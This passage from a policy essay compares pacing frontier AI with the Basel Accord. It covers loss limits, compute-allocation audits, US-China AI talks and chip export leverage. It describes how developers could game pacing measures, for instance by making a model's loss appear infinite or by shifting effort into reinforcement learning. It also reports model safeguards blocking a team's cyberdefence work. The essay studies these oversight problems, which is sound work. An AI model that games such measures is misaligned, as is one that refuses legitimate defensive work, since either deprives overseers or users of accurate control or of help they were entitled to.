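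Deliberate evasion is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model whose developer prevents it from ever writing the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token with a Z, so its loss is infinite and it appears far from the limit. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Some changes would also be hard to classify, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

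Developers can also raise capability without lowering pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this later stage of training does not affect pretraining loss. A loss limit would give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, much as banks under the accord moved into assets with low weights.

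Companies could also keep inventing better training methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could then catch up very quickly if the limit ended or someone stole the methods. They still support a limit on loss as one part of a larger agreement, because even a temporary delay would give safety research more time. Their support depends on having a reasonable third party judge compliance, and Pachocki did not name one.

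Another possible measure is how a developer divides its computing power. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company uses 66% of its computing power to improve capabilities when there is no limit and 20% when there is one. Companies would log every job on their chips, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

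A limit only on the share of computing power used for capabilities research would weaken as companies grew. If a company's total computing power grew to 3.3 times its original size, 20% of it would support as much capabilities research as 66% had before. Someone also has to decide what counts as improving capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much than too little. They note that counting all of a company's work would be simplest but would leave no room for safety research.

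Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the division of computing power together with two other figures, the share of AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Several figures together would be harder to manipulate than one, and the loss limit could be among them. The history of risk weights suggests that developers should expect to revise any measure within a few years, so an agreement needs a revision procedure from the start.

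### The United States and China

A dozen countries negotiated the Basel Accord. Fewer might be enough to agree on limits for the most advanced AI models, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. But the governments that negotiated in Basel were mostly allies whose central bankers had met regularly for years.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, and China's commerce ministry described the talks as the countries' first dialogue on AI. After the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi later that week, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement.

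The two governments published nearly matching statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both mention "risks and benefits", but the American version calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Neither statement sets a limit on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to report.

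Trump had told the UN General Assembly days earlier that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so a treaty with common limits seemed far off. A reporting channel is still useful. Governments took nearly a century to cooperate fully against epidemics, and they began by exchanging information and agreeing on how to classify diseases. In AI, they could begin by defining a reportable incident. At the Security Council, Amodei similarly proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways to verify them, and then a global alert system.

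Other countries may see common limits as a way to keep them behind. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, one of the organization's founders, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". She also observes that the testing requirements Amodei and Altman favour would be easiest for a few rich companies to meet. Oatley and Nabors's account of Basel gives these countries some reason to be suspicious.

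### Access as leverage

The United States and the United Kingdom could press for a capital standard because an international bank could hardly operate without access to New York and London. The European Union has some similar leverage over AI, since the AI Act applies to any general-purpose model offered on its market, wherever the developer is based. As with the countercyclical buffer, a developer gains no advantage in Europe by basing itself in a country with looser rules.

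But a developer can leave the European market and still have very large markets elsewhere. It can also use its strongest model only for research inside the company, and so need no foreign customers. Models with published weights are even harder to exclude, because anyone with a copy can run them. These models also have defensive uses. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models against a cyberattack, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

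The closest equivalent in AI to access to the New York and London financial markets is access to advanced chips, which a developer needs whether it sells a model abroad or keeps it to itself. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, and Roytburg lists looser restrictions among Xi's main requests. Washington could offer more chips in return for limits that both sides can verify. It would have to accept the same limits for its own companies, and if the agreement failed, chips already delivered would be hard to take back. China can reduce this leverage by making better chips itself, so the offer will probably lose value as the two governments wait.
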